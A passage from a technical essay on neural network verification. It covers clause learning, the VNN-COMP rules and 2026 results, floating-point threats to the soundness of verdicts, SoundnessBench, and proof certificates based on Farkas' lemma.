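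Conflicts found under one order of splits can be useful under another, so BICCOS can also build several shallow trees before the main search and share cuts between them. In the two-ReLU example, one tree could split on the first ReLU and another on the second. Each tree would close its inactive case immediately, and the two resulting cuts together prove the property. Zhou and colleagues claim that this multi-tree search significantly improves performance, but their results hardly support this. It raised the verified share from 52.0% to 52.5% on CNN-B-Adv and lowered it from 62.5% to 61.5% on CIFAR-100. The 54.5% that they cite for CNN-B-Adv comes from a configuration that can also use cuts from the mixed-integer solver.

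Conflicts can also be reused across related queries. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) carries clauses over from one query to the next if both concern the same network and the second query's constraints are at least as strict. Any counterexample to the second query is also a counterexample to the first, so the old clauses remain valid. For example, the clause "the second ReLU is active", learned for y ≥ 2.5, still holds for y ≥ 2.6 or a smaller input region. It does not hold for y ≥ 1.5, because the input (0.8, 0.9) makes the second ReLU inactive and gives y = 1.7.

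### The SAT-ReLU benchmark

VNN-COMP 2026 included SAT-ReLU, a benchmark of 100 random 3-SAT formulas, the kind of problem CDCL was designed for. Each formula has 2 to 100 variables and is encoded as a network. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Vibecheck and Bright each solved all 100.

A verifier built around bound propagation can therefore handle purely logical problems of this size. But even DPLL without clause learning quickly solves random 3-SAT formulas with 100 variables. If a formula is satisfiable, a verifier may also find a satisfying assignment by an attack, with little or no case splitting.

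Four perfect scores cannot show whether clause learning helps on larger formulas, where some tools would start to time out. Random formulas are also a poor test of clause learning, because CDCL has been most successful on industrial formulas, whose structure it can exploit. α,β-CROWN cannot serve as a no-learning control either, because BICCOS lets it learn from closed cases.

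## What the annual verification competition shows

Most published comparisons of verifiers come from the developers of one of the tools being compared. In VNN-COMP, the organizers run every tool themselves, on the same problems and on machines that cost the same to rent. The competition is therefore good evidence of which verifiers perform best, but weaker evidence of why, because a ranking compares whole programs and each program combines many techniques.

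### The rules

An instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Each team chooses one of three cloud machines of equal cost. One has 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU. The other two have an Nvidia GPU but only 32 or 8 cores.

The proposer of a benchmark sets a time limit for each instance, and the limits should total no more than six hours. The limit is 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu instances and 20 seconds for each of the 1,080 instances of SafeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers. The organizers also measure each tool's start-up time on tiny networks and adjust its time limits accordingly.

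A correct verdict earns 10 points, whether it is sat or unsat, and a timeout or an "unknown" earns none. A wrong verdict loses 150 points, up from 100 in 2022, so it cancels fifteen correct ones. The rules for 2024 to 2026 give no bonus for speed.

The organizers then divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the best tool's points and multiply by 100, which gives every benchmark equal weight. The Cersyve benchmark had 12 instances in 2026, so each one counted 90 times as much as a SafeNLP instance.

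For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reported sat has to provide a valid counterexample. An unsat verdict therefore counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

Teams propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones to include. Since 2024, a benchmark has needed votes from at least half of the participants to enter the regular track, and at least one vote to enter the extended track. Teams may tune their tools for each benchmark but must fix the settings before the organizers publish the final instances.

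### Rankings since 2020

The table lists the leading tools in order. From 2024 on, the places are those in the regular track.

| Year | Leading tools | Methods | Machines | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | no ranking | – | each team's own | – |
| 2021 | α,β-CROWN, VeriNet | linear bounds with branch and bound | GPU for the winner | below third |
| 2022 | α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB, VeriNet | linear bounds with branch and bound | GPU for all three | below third |
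| 2023 | α,β-CROWN, Marabou, PyRAT | linear bounds with branch and bound; SMT-style search; zonotopes with branch and bound | GPU for the winner, CPU for Marabou | second |
| 2024 | α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Marabou | the same three | GPU for the winner, CPU for the others | third |
| 2025 | α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT | linear bounds with branch and bound; clause learning with linear bounds; zonotopes with branch and bound | GPU for the first two, CPU for PyRAT | not listed |
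| 2026 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT | linear bounds with branch and bound; a mixture of methods; zonotopes with branch and bound | GPU for all three | not listed |

α,β-CROWN has won every year since the organizers introduced standard machines in 2021. After the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues observed that the best tools seem to be converging on GPU-based bound propagation with branch and bound.

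Marabou did best in 2023 and 2024, long after bound propagation had taken over the top of the ranking. In 2024 it entered 11 of the 12 regular benchmarks and came third on a machine without a GPU. According to Brix and colleagues, that version combined abstract interpretation with a specialized convex optimization procedure and used split-and-conquer to run in parallel. The version that did well was therefore the hybrid solver, whose search no longer depended on Reluplex's repairs.

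Marabou is missing from the lists of participants for 2025 and 2026, and the competition reports do not explain why. One of the eight teams that submitted tools in 2025 withdrew during the evaluation, but Kaulen and colleagues do not name it. The last two rankings therefore do not show how Marabou compares with current tools. NeuralSAT, the closest thing to a logical solver in those rankings, placed eighth in 2024, second in 2025 and fourth in 2026.

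The largest network in the organizers' overview of benchmarks is VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters that first appeared in the competition in 2022. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. In 2026 α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGGNet-16 instances, returning unsat for each. But the network's size is a poor measure of how difficult these proofs are, because some instances allow only one pixel to change.

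Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. For a new benchmark in 2026, Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks to be robust and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties of each, with 1,000 seconds per property. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000, including 14.33% of the properties of one CIFAR-10 network. He then chose 60 properties of varying difficulty. α,β-CROWN had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds on 18 of them and had timed out on 18 more. In the competition it solved 38 of the 60, more than any other tool.

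### The 2026 scores

The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The last column counts wrong verdicts and missing counterexamples.

| Place | Tool | Score | Unsat | Sat | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
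| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN had the best score, or shared it, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. It also won the extended track, with the maximum score of 600.

PyRAT ranked above NeuralSAT only because of the penalty for incorrect results. NeuralSAT proved more properties than PyRAT and gave correct verdicts on 963 of the 1,080 SafeNLP instances, but 86 incorrect results reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. Without the penalty, its correct verdicts there would have earned 89.2 points, just enough to put it in third place. NeuralSAT's ranking therefore reflects the reliability of its answers more than whether clause learning speeds up a search.

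The score gap between the top two tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, comes largely from attacks, which search for counterexamples. On a benchmark of traffic sign classifiers, no tool proved any property, but α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. This put α,β-CROWN 38.9 points ahead on the benchmark, out of a total lead of 65.4 points across the track.

One tool's results can also change other tools' scores. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales that came tenth overall, reported unsat on all 200 instances of a benchmark of small vision Transformers. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them and received 61.5 points, but would have received 100 without ACT in the competition. The benchmark's proposers had excluded nearly all instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. The competition therefore provides no independent check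 of ACT's 77 additional proofs.

### Vibecheck

Vibecheck first entered the competition in 2026. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, describe it as "vibe-coded". They built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly using the language model Opus 4.8. Bak also helps organize the competition and had earlier developed nnenum, a verifier based on star sets.

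The program combines most of the numerical methods that other verifiers use. It includes linear bound propagation, slopes tuned as in α-CROWN, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. Its developers think that the branch-and-bound solver may be new, but the other components follow published methods.

Vibecheck reached 97% of the winner's score, had or tied for the best score on 15 benchmarks, and gave no incorrect results. α,β-CROWN's developers have worked on their tool since at least 2021. Vibecheck's result suggests that much of their advantage over other teams came from implementing and combining known methods, and that a coding tool can now greatly shorten this work. The result is not evidence for any one method, because Ladner and colleagues do not report how Vibecheck performs with individual parts switched off.

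### ACAS Xu in 2017 and 2026

ACAS Xu is the only family of networks used both to test Reluplex and in the current competition. In 2017, Reluplex settled 166 of 171 combinations of network and property in about ten days. The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, proving 139 properties and finding 47 counterexamples. Under that limit, each tool could have spent at most six hours on the whole set.

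Property 1, which limits the score of "clear of conflict" for a distant, slow intruder, shows the change most clearly. Reluplex took 109.6 hours to prove it for 41 networks, about 2.7 hours each, and timed out on the other four. The first 45 instances in the 2026 results appear to test this property, since they are all unsat and the next group is mostly sat. PyRAT took one to three seconds on each.

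Better algorithms can account for only part of a speedup of several thousand times. The machines of 2026 are faster, and PyRAT ran on one with 32 cores and a GPU. Developers have also had time to tune their tools on these networks, which have been a standard test since 2017.

Methods other than GPU-based bound propagation also made this progress. nnenum, which uses star sets and linear programs on a machine without a GPU, also proved all 139 true properties. It lost points because it missed two counterexamples and received a penalty for a third. With only five inputs and 300 ReLUs, ACAS Xu networks are now easy for several quite different methods. Results differ more on image classifiers. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties and PyRAT proved 88, while nnenum did not enter.

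### Bounds without branching

SuperSimple, which Kaulen entered as a baseline, shows how far a verifier gets without case splitting. It first runs projected gradient descent, a standard adversarial attack that changes the input step by step to make the output worse. If this finds no counterexample, SuperSimple computes a bound with CROWN and then tunes the slopes with α-CROWN. It reports "unsat" if the bound proves the property and "unknown" otherwise.

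The attack alone found 1,007 counterexamples, more than NeuralSAT and 85% as many as α,β-CROWN. VNN-COMP awards as many points for a counterexample (a "sat" verdict) as for a proof, so teams can earn many points without any verification method.

The bounds proved 544 properties, or 27% as many as the 1,982 that α,β-CROWN proved. The share varied greatly from one benchmark to another:

| Benchmark | Networks | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
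|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare | malware classifiers | 120 | 121 |
| CORA | image classifiers | 21 | 25 |
| Dist Shift | digit classifiers with a generative model | 53 | 64 |
| ACAS Xu | collision avoidance | 54 | 139 |
| SafeNLP | sentence classifiers | 161 | 418 |
| LinearizeNN | aircraft taxiing controllers | 14 | 59 |
| NN4Sys | networks for databases and video streaming | 26 | 194 |
| CIFAR-100 | image classifiers | 0 | 127 |
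| TinyImageNet | image classifiers | 0 | 139 |

Bounds alone proved nearly all of the true properties on MalBeWare. On ACAS Xu, they proved 39% of the true properties, and the other 85 required splitting or some other refinement.

The two zeros are weak evidence about bounds in general, because the proposers of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet had removed every instance that plain CROWN could prove. They did the same for the vision Transformers. These three benchmarks account for 389 of α,β-CROWN's proofs. Without them, SuperSimple's share rises from 27% to 34%.

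Even that figure probably understates what bounds can do. SuperSimple ran on a machine without a GPU and solved nothing on eight benchmarks, including MetaRoom, where seven other tools each proved at least 91 of the 100 properties. The results do not show whether SuperSimple's bounds there were too loose, too slow to compute or not computed at all because of a software problem.

The difference between SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN reflects more than branch and bound, because α,β-CROWN also had a GPU, cutting planes, a mixed-integer solver for small networks and settings tuned to each benchmark. Still, a single bounding pass, even with tuned slopes, was not enough for most of its proofs in the competition.

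### What else the rankings measure

A tool receives no points on a benchmark it cannot process. Bright, a GPU verifier from the University of Kent, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. It scored 1000.5 points on the 11 benchmarks it entered, and PyRAT scored 995.4 on the same 11. But PyRAT also earned 818 points on the other 13, so it came third and Bright came seventh. Their ranks differ mostly because PyRAT supports a wider range of networks and operations, and a tool with better bounds can easily finish behind one with wider support.

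α,β-CROWN has both. It builds on auto_LiRPA, which derives bounds for arbitrary computational graphs, and it entered every benchmark. On a benchmark of Lyapunov functions for a drone, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, while no other tool solved more than nine.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed that benchmark and six others in the regular track, one of them with collaborators. A team is likely to propose problems that its own tool can process and that it has studied closely. On these seven benchmarks, α,β-CROWN averaged 92 points and PyRAT averaged 54. On the other 17, α,β-CROWN scored 100 on each and PyRAT averaged 84. α,β-CROWN would still have won without its own team's benchmarks, but its lead over PyRAT would have shrunk from about 22 to 16 points per benchmark. Its lead over Vibecheck, which scored slightly more than α,β-CROWN on the seven, would have grown from about 3 to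 4.

Tuning also affects the results. NNV's developers choose the order of their methods for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers use the same settings throughout. Kaulen says he entered SuperSimple partly because current verifiers are complicated to configure. An engineer with a new network has no settings tuned for it and may see a different ranking. Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning in future competitions.

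Most benchmarks give each input value a lower and an upper limit, so the input region is a box. This shape suits bound propagation, because maximizing a linear function over a box takes one line of arithmetic. A verifier built around an LP solver can also accept constraints that link several inputs, but this ability helps little in the competition.

The MetaRoom benchmark concerns a camera that moves slightly along one axis or turns around another. The true set of images depends on a single parameter, but the specification is a box that gives every pixel its own range. A verifier therefore has to consider combinations of pixel values that no camera position produces. VNN-LIB 2.0, the new specification format in 2026, allows more general constraints, but every regular benchmark was still available in the old format.

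The rankings also give mixed evidence about GPUs. In 2024, the tools in second to fifth place all ran on the machine with 64 cores and no GPU, while three of the four tools that used a GPU finished in the last three places. In 2025, PyRAT came third on the same CPU machine with 1228.4 points, ahead of CORA, which used a GPU and scored 987.2.

PyRAT switched to a GPU machine in 2026 and came third again. It had 78% of the score of the winner, α,β-CROWN, in 2025 and 77% in 2026. The benchmarks and the competing tools also changed between the two years, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the GPU.

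The top eight tools in 2026 all ran on GPU machines, but NNV, in fifth place, used the GPU only for a statistical method that gives probabilistic guarantees. Its star-set methods ran on the CPU, so fewer tools relied on GPUs for their proofs than the list of machines suggests.

### Verifiers that complement one another

Which tool is faster can also vary from one instance to another. On the first ACAS Xu instance of 2026, nnenum took 0.99 seconds and PyRAT took 2.06. On the eighteenth, nnenum took 77.5 seconds and PyRAT took 1.93. The ranking does not reflect these differences because both tools solved both instances, but a shorter time limit would have changed which tool earned the points.

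In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) studied such differences by testing CPU-based and GPU-based verifiers on robustness properties of 79 networks. They ran the tools as an ordinary user would, whereas developers in VNN-COMP adapt their tools to the benchmarks. No verifier was best on all instances. They assessed how much each verifier adds to the others with measures such as the Shapley value, which averages a tool's contribution over all the groups of tools it could join. They concluded that a portfolio of several verifiers could be more efficient than any single one.

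The 2026 results leave less room for such gains. α,β-CROWN solved every instance of 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, and another tool solved more instances or earned more points on only three. But its developers had prepared settings for these problems. Marabou's developers offer both Gurobi and their own search for the same reason, and Vibecheck likewise includes a collection of bounding methods and solvers.

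## Floating-point errors and the soundness of verdicts

The definition of soundness refers to what a verifier reports, but the proofs behind most verifiers assume exact arithmetic. The programs themselves usually compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits and round off the rest. An unsat verdict can therefore be wrong even if the method behind it is sound on paper. Errors can enter in three places:

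- The verifier rounds while it computes, so an upper bound can come out slightly too low.
- The deployed network rounds as well, so it computes a slightly different function from the real-valued one that the verifier analysed.
- The verifier's code may contain bugs.

### How the order of additions changes a result

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2^24, which is 16,777,216, but not 16,777,217, which the hardware normally rounds down to 16,777,216. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions:

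- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In 64-bit arithmetic both orders give 1, but the same problem appears at 2^53. Smaller errors also occur with ordinary values. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6, so whether the sum meets a requirement to be at most 0.6 depends on the order of addition.

A neuron may add up thousands of products. The order of the additions depends on the software library and the processor. On a GPU, it can change from one run to the next because parallel cores may finish their parts of the sum in a different order.

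### Rounding inside the verifier

Suppose the property is y ≤ 2.5 and the exact upper bound for a case is 2.50000001. Near 2.5, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00000024 apart, so the verifier rounds the bound to 2.5 and concludes that the case contains no violation. If y can reach 2.50000001, the unsat verdict is wrong.

Optimization solvers also use tolerances. By default, Gurobi accepts a value within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number as whole. Katz and colleagues gave it an encoding with a very large constant, which can let an inactive ReLU output 2.5 when its 0–1 variable is 10⁻⁵. Gurobi may treat that variable as 0 and return a false counterexample. Tight limits prevent most of this error. With a constant of 2, a variable of 10⁻⁵ allows an output of only 0.00002.

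Running the network on the returned input exposes a false counterexample, but no such simple check exists for a false proof. Zombori and colleagues (2021) showed that an attacker can exploit this kind of weakness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) reports that the attack targeted numerical problems in the mixed-integer solver that a verifier relies on.

Researchers disagree about whether bound propagation has the same weakness. Szász and colleagues list CROWN among the methods that account for floating-point errors and correctly bound the real-valued output. But Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, constructed networks for which these errors make CROWN give wrong results. They say that some bound propagation methods account for rounding but most did not. A constructed failure is stronger evidence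 than a general classification, so an implementation of CROWN may not handle rounding safely.

In the CROWN experiment, the attacker supplies the network. This could happen if a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an outside developer's network. The experiment does not show how often CROWN errs on networks that nobody has manipulated.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Jia and Rinard also studied the case where the attacker cannot change the network. They trained robust classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and verified them with MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They then ran the networks with five implementations of convolution available in PyTorch, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. One of the GPU implementations uses the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but has larger rounding errors.

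The first experiment changed a single pixel by at most 10⁻⁶ and measured the effect on the output. The output fluctuated irregularly, although no ReLU switched between active and inactive. Without a switch, the network is a linear function of the pixel, so the irregularity came from rounding. The implementations also gave different results after only one layer.

For every implementation of the network, Jia and Rinard found pairs of images that contradict a verdict. MIPVerify's verdict was that the network gives the same label to every image within the tolerance of the first image. The second image was within that tolerance, but the implementation gave it a different label. Jia and Rinard checked the distance between the images in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, so the contradiction does not depend on which precision is used to measure it.

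These pairs exist because some true properties barely hold. Let m(x) be the correct class's smallest lead over any other class, across all images within the tolerance of x. m(x) changes continuously with x, and it is positive at an image where the network is robust and negative at one that the network misclassifies. Somewhere between the two images, it must therefore be positive but smaller than any chosen rounding error. Jia and Rinard obtained their first images by dimming natural images until the proof barely succeeded, so their results show that false verdicts exist close to the boundary but do not show that they are common among ordinary test images.

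The experiment also has two sources of rounding error, because MIPVerify's solver uses 64-bit arithmetic and the deployed networks use 32-bit. A contradiction alone does not show which of them caused it.

Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A theoretically sound verifier correctly bounds the output of the real-valued network, even if it computes the bound in floating point. A practically sound verifier bounds every output the deployed program can produce. They prove that a theoretically sound verifier may not be practically sound.

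Interval arithmetic can be made theoretically sound by *outward rounding*, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, but the resulting proof may not hold for a deployed program that adds the same numbers in a different order. Suppose the verifier computes (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 in 32-bit floating point. No step needs rounding, so it obtains the interval from 1 to 1 and proves that the sum is at least 0.5. A deployed program that adds 1 to 16,777,216 before subtracting loses the 1 to rounding and outputs 0. If the verifier had used that order too, outward rounding would have given an interval from 0 to 2, which contains both results.

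A verifier would therefore need to know the order of the additions, or allow for every order. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time, and an ACAS Xu neuron adds about fifty. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness takes much more computation than theoretical soundness, and they know of no verifier that is practically sound when the order can vary at random.

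Existing verifiers have been tested on networks built to detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in a chosen environment. The real-valued version of such a network is harmless, so a verifier that analyses it finds nothing wrong. All the tested verifiers failed to bound the outputs of the deployed networks. Using exact arithmetic would not have helped, because the verifier would still have analysed the harmless function.

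This result concerns deliberate sabotage, so it matters most to someone verifying a network from an untrusted source. In an ordinary trained network, the deployed outputs usually differ only slightly from the real-valued ones, so a proof with a comfortable margin is likely to hold for the deployed network too.

### Remedies and their costs

Rational arithmetic removes the verifier's own rounding errors, but it was too slow for Reluplex. Jia and Rinard report that researchers had also extended mixed-integer solvers to give exact or conservative results, but these solvers performed poorly and nobody had yet applied them to neural networks.

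Outward rounding takes less computation than exact arithmetic but loosens the bounds. With three decimal places, one third lies between 0.333 and 0.334, so the sum of three thirds lies between 0.999 and 1.002. The gap starts out far smaller in floating point, but it grows with the number of operations. The verifier also has to round every operation in a controlled direction and, like GPUPoly, cannot use standard matrix libraries.

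PyRAT's developers have narrowed their claim of floating-point soundness. Their description in the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues does not restrict the claim to one type of processor, but the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues restricts it to CPUs. PyRAT moved to a GPU machine in 2026, and the report does not list which of its proofs used the GPU. PyRAT received no penalties, but this does not show that it handles rounding soundly.

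A safety margin is easier to add to an existing verifier. Instead of y ≤ 2.5, the verifier proves y ≤ 2.499. An arbitrary margin gives no guarantee, and Jia and Rinard warn that ad hoc adjustments cannot solve the problem. A margin derived from an error analysis can. When a program adds n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about

(n − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ · (sum of their absolute values),

whatever the order. For 50 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, this is about 0.0003. For the sum of 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216, it is about 4, so a verifier with this margin would no longer claim that the result is at least 0.5.

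Such a margin can cover errors in the deployed network as well as in the verifier. But it must allow for the worst error in every layer and for the way later layers amplify it, so it may be far larger than any error that occurs. Many true properties would then remain unproven. Jia and Rinard note that nobody had applied existing floating-point analysis methods to computations as large as neural network inference, which can involve millions of operations.

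Rechecking a proof in 64-bit arithmetic makes each rounding error about 500 million times smaller. This catches cases that closed only because of 32-bit rounding, such as the bound of 2.50000001. However, 64-bit arithmetic uses more memory and is much slower on many GPUs. A complete recheck also has to bound every closed case again, and a hard query can have hundreds of thousands of them. Even then, the recheck does not guarantee the result, because 64-bit numbers round too, and it does not cover a network deployed in 32 bits.

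Another option is to quantize the network so that it computes with integers or with fixed-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary places. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no value overflows. Jia and Rinard recommend quantized networks to eliminate floating-point problems, and Szász and colleagues note that fixed-point arithmetic has a bounded rounding error. The engineer must then accept any loss of accuracy from quantization and use a verifier that models the quantized operations.

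### Whether leaving SMT caused the problem

General SMT solvers can reason exactly about real numbers or even about floating-point operations, so abandoning them meant losing that exactness. But Reluplex had already given it up when it adopted floating point for speed. Jia and Rinard found that by 2020 all the SMT solvers in use for neural networks computed with inexact floating point. They add that other researchers had seen both Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally give wrong results on large benchmarks.

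Developers in both traditions therefore gave up exactness for speed. Bound propagation is in one respect easier to make safe than simplex, because it performs a predictable series of multiplications and additions, and a developer can round each one outward. Simplex uses rounded values to choose pivots and to decide whether a case is infeasible, so an error can change either decision. The limited memory of GPUs then gave developers a new incentive to accept the larger rounding errors of 32-bit arithmetic.

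Neither logical decision procedures nor numerical optimization protects against programming errors. Checking a proof certificate can reveal both programming errors and rounding errors in the verifier, provided the checker is correct and uses exact arithmetic.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Under VNN-COMP's usual rules, a false proof earns full points if no other tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks in 2026 address this weakness. SAT-ReLU encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, so the correct verdicts are known in advance. SoundnessBench has 60 instances on two image-sized networks. Some of these instances have a counterexample that the designers planted and made hard for standard attacks to find. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, based on a 2024 study by Xingjian Zhou and colleagues.

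The results of SoundnessBench were as follows.

| Tool | Unsat | Sat | Penalties | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 530 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 440 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 210 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 140 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | −930 |

The counterexamples were well hidden. SuperSimple found none of them, although its standard attack did well elsewhere in the competition. Five tools received credit for exactly 14 proofs, which suggests that the other 46 instances contain counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them but lost first place on its own team's benchmark because of a single penalty.

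Vibecheck and CORA both avoided false proofs, but their clean records reflect different performance. Vibecheck found most of the violations, producing 39 counterexamples without a penalty, whereas CORA found none and left those instances undecided.

SoundnessBench is better suited to detecting coding bugs than to detecting rounding errors. A coding error in a relaxation may exclude real network behaviour by a wide margin and so cause the verifier to miss a planted counterexample. A rounding error of 10⁻⁶ changes the verdict only if the property holds or fails by about that much.

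ACT also looks for bugs by running the network on sample inputs and comparing the neurons' values with the bounds it has computed. If a value lies clearly outside its bounds, the bounds are wrong. This check needs no known verdicts, but it can miss an error that affects only inputs outside the sample.

### What counts as a counterexample

Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it violated the specification's constraints by no more than a fixed tolerance. The tolerance was meant to allow for rounding errors, but it also allowed counterexamples to properties that are true. In the two-ReLU example, y is at most 2 within the input region, so the property y ≤ 2.00005 is true. One verifier may prove this property while another returns the input (1.0001, 0), which is slightly outside the region and gives y = 2.0002. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the organizers would have had to accept both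 answers, although they contradict each other.

For 2026, Ladner and colleagues removed the tolerance on inputs, so (1.0001, 0) is now invalid. They run the network on each submitted input using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is correct and refutes any unsat verdict on that instance. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted it still receives full points, but other tools are not penalized.

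The input (1, 0) falls into this last group. It lies inside the region, and its output of 2 is only 0.00005 too low to violate the property. A verifier would receive ten points either for returning this input or for proving the property. The new rule therefore still gives points for contradictory answers in a few borderline cases, but it no longer treats the property as both true and false. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to the boundary still depend on how their reference software rounds.

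The strict input rule can reject a real violation if the tool that found it stores it carelessly. The 32-bit floating-point number closest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015. If an input's upper limit is 0.1 and an attack pushes the input to that limit, the stored value may lie just outside the region.

### How to read the penalties

The competition's penalty table is headed "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample, so it combines false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. Only a false proof shows that a verifier is unsound.

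Agate received 955 penalties, far more than any other tool, and had no counterexamples accepted. Its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples made them invalid. Agate received 661 of these penalties on SafeNLP, where 662 instances have counterexamples.

Of NeuralSAT's 94 penalties, 8 were on SoundnessBench and 86 on SafeNLP. The detailed results show SafeNLP penalties on instances whose correct verdict is sat, such as numbers 57, 66 and 74. NeuralSAT received credit for 573 of the 662 sat instances, so all 86 penalties could be among the remaining 89. But the results mark a penalty only with a cross in place of the running time, so NeuralSAT may have either reported unsat or returned an invalid counterexample.

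Invalid counterexamples seem more likely on SafeNLP. On number 57, ten other tools found valid counterexamples, and SuperSimple's attack took 0.11 seconds. The 2025 and 2026 reports also list the same version of NeuralSAT's source code, while the rule for counterexamples became stricter. This evidence doesn't settle whether NeuralSAT's proofs are unreliable or only its counterexample files are. Settling that would require NeuralSAT's recorded answers.

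A low penalty count is not strong evidence of soundness either. SobolBox samples a network's inputs and searches for extreme outputs. If the extremes it finds satisfy the property, it reports unsat, although it has not ruled out worse outputs elsewhere. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound, but the competition credited SobolBox with 204 unsat verdicts and penalized it only twice.

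## Proofs that a separate program can check

A sat verdict comes with an input that anyone can run through the network. For an unsat verdict, the user has to trust the verifier unless it also writes a proof certificate that a separate, simpler program can check.

VNN-COMP does not require certificates, which is how SobolBox earned points for unsat verdicts that rest only on sampled inputs, refined by general-purpose optimizers. In the two-ReLU example it would find y = 2 at a corner and correctly report that y ≤ 2.5 holds. But such a search can miss a narrow peak, and three ReLUs are enough to build one. The function

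(ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − w) + ReLU(x − 2w)) / w

is 1 at x = w and 0 everywhere outside the interval from 0 to 2w. If w is a billionth, a sample will almost certainly miss the peak. The function is flat everywhere else, so an optimizer has no slope to follow.

Ladner and colleagues' detailed results suggest that SobolBox mostly guessed right. Of its 204 credited unsat verdicts, 195 were on four benchmarks where other tools settled every instance. SobolBox matched α,β-CROWN's maximum score on two of these, LinearizeNN and TLLVerifyBench. The other nine verdicts were on cGAN, a benchmark of image generators where no other tool proved more than eight properties. Both of SobolBox's penalties were also on cGAN.

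### Farkas' lemma

A short certificate can prove that a set of linear constraints has no solution. Any x that satisfies constraints of the form a·x ≤ b also satisfies the inequality obtained by multiplying each one by a nonnegative number and adding the results. If the variables cancel and the right-hand side is negative, the result is a false inequality such as 0 ≤ −0.5, so no x can satisfy all the constraints. Farkas' lemma states that such multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution, so an infeasible LP always has a certificate with one number per constraint.

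Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, adapted the lemma to the form that simplex uses, with equations A·V = 0 and bounds l ≤ V ≤ u. Exactly one of two things is true:

- some V satisfies the equations and the bounds
- some vector w makes w·A·V negative for every V within the bounds

In the second case no solution exists, because A·V = 0 would make w·A·V equal to 0. The entries of w may have either sign, since they multiply equations.

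For the two-ReLU network and the query y ≥ 2.5, the equations are:

- e1: x1 + x2 − z1 = 0
- e2: x1 − x2 − z2 = 0
- e3: r1 + r2 − y = 0

If both ReLUs are active, there are two more equations, e4: z1 − r1 = 0 and e5: z2 − r2 = 0. Adding all five equations gives 2·x1 − y = 0. This is impossible because x1 is at most 1 and y is at least 2.5, so the left-hand side is at most −0.5. The certificate for this case consists only of the weights on the five equations, w = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

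A slightly wrong vector usually also works. If rounding turns the fourth entry into 0.999, the sum becomes 2·x1 − y − 0.001·z1 + 0.001·r1. With z1 ≥ 0 and r1 ≤ 2, this is at most −0.498, which is still a contradiction. The checker can confirm this without any information about how the verifier found the numbers or how accurately it computed them.

### Proof trees in Marabou

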